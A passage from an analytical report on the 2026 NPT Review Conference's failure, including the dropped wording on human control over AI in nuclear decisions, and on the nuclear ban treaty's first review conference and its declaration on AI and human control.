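The news site InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the AI wording in earlier drafts, which would fit its stance on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. But the new mention of benefits echoes the American, British and French complaint about that resolution. The three may have asked for it, but the talks were private by then and there is no direct evidence that they did. Viet was also cutting the number of operative paragraphs by half, so one determined objector could have been enough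 to get the wording changed.

All five nuclear-weapon states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a sentence limited to those decisions would have restated their policies. The deleted text was broader, and the real objection may have been that agreeing to it at an NPT conference would have given other members a standard to hold the five to.

The conference therefore took no agreed position on AI. Adopting the last draft would only have listed emerging technologies as a topic for voluntary talks. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) judged that the conference had failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. This is right about the outcome, though delegates did debate the link. Guterres's request that the treaty evolve to ensure that humans never cede control got no further than the third draft. Neither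 the United Nations nor Elbahtimy records any draft wording specific to quantum computing, which Guterres had named alongside AI.

### What failure means

The treaty remains in force when a review conference fails. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that evening that the treaty's "legal commitments and obligations" remained. The commitments from earlier conferences also stand, though states still disagree about how binding they are.

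Members lost the new text, which would have given them an agreed call to ratify the test-ban treaty, the sessions on national reports, and a common starting point for the next review in 2031. Even if that conference succeeds, 21 years will have passed since the last agreed document. The Netherlands and other states had proposed holding the conference a year earlier, but found too little support.

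Some specialists think such documents matter little. Hartwell and Spilman argued this before the conference ended, and a reader replying to Elbahtimy argued that the apparent success or failure of these conferences has historically had little effect. Past conferences provide evidence for this view. American officials stopped accepting the disarmament steps of 2000 within five years. The number of usable warheads rose after 2017 despite the document agreed in 2010, and no member left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022.

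Elbahtimy calls this a "self-soothing argument". He says treaties get their strength from political authority and members' willingness to keep investing in them, as well as from their legal text. In his view, three failures show that members can no longer agree on what the treaty is for, what threatens it or how to sustain it. Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) report in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* that Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime" but later described it as "not surprising".

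Lennon's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* quotes Nakamitsu telling the nuclear-weapon states that it was "simply wrong" to assume they could neglect disarmament and others would still uphold non-proliferation.

Elbahtimy argues persuasively that the divisions are serious, but it is harder to show that the lack of an agreed document makes them worse. A vague text would have left the same disagreements in place, and he concedes that the last draft was so weak that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to it. Each of the three conferences also broke down over a different regional dispute. Because the treaty has about 190 members and its conferences customarily decide by consensus, almost any major war can produce an objection that diplomats in New York have no power to resolve.

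If failure itself were weakening the treaty's authority, governments should start to behave differently because of it. So far there is little sign of this in the debates about nuclear weapons in Iran, South Korea and Poland, which are mostly about military attacks or American protection. The effect may appear first in cooperation that depends on goodwill, such as accepting stricter inspections or helping to enforce the rules against another member. The review process is already losing support. On the last day, the American delegate said of the process that members may have witnessed "the end of the relevancy".

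### Guterres's later appeals

In a statement on 22 May, Guterres regretted that the conference had fallen short and asked states to use every available means of dialogue to reduce nuclear risks. In his speech on 29 September, he returned to the subject of technology and warned that advances were raising the odds of mistake and miscalculation. According to Xinhua, he urged nuclear-armed states to resume dialogue and said that the safeguards built up over decades were breaking down just when the world needed them most. He addressed his proposals to governments and offered no new plan for changing the NPT.

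### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

In November Guterres turned to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. The General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to allAfrica (2026). The treaty took effect in 2021 and prohibits its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for the five nuclear-weapon states, but it binds only countries that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

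All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, and 46 countries came as observers. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus on the last day.

The declaration took the position on AI that the NPT conference had dropped. It warned that using AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the risks, and it called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Agreement was much easier than at the NPT conference because none of the participating governments had such systems. The demand adds to political pressure, but nuclear-armed states have no obligation to respond.

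*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the parties also rejected what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, argued that it "defies credibility" to think states can keep nuclear weapons forever without anyone using them. The arithmetic supports him if the risk never falls, since at a constant 0.5 per cent a year, for example, the chance of at least one use within a century would be about 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A government that believes in deterrence would answer that the risk can be reduced, and that giving up the weapons might make large conventional wars more likely. Mabhongo's argument is strong against keeping the weapons indefinitely, but it does not show how quickly or in what order states could safely disarm.

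The most practical result was an agreement on a UN-managed programme to match communities affected by more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions with offers of help from governments and other donors. The parties postponed a trust fund that would have provided money more regularly. Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, credited the conference with influencing Britain and France, two nuclear powers that did not attend. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans, and France had expanded its compensation law. The timing suggests she may be right, but veterans and other survivors had been pressing both governments for decades.
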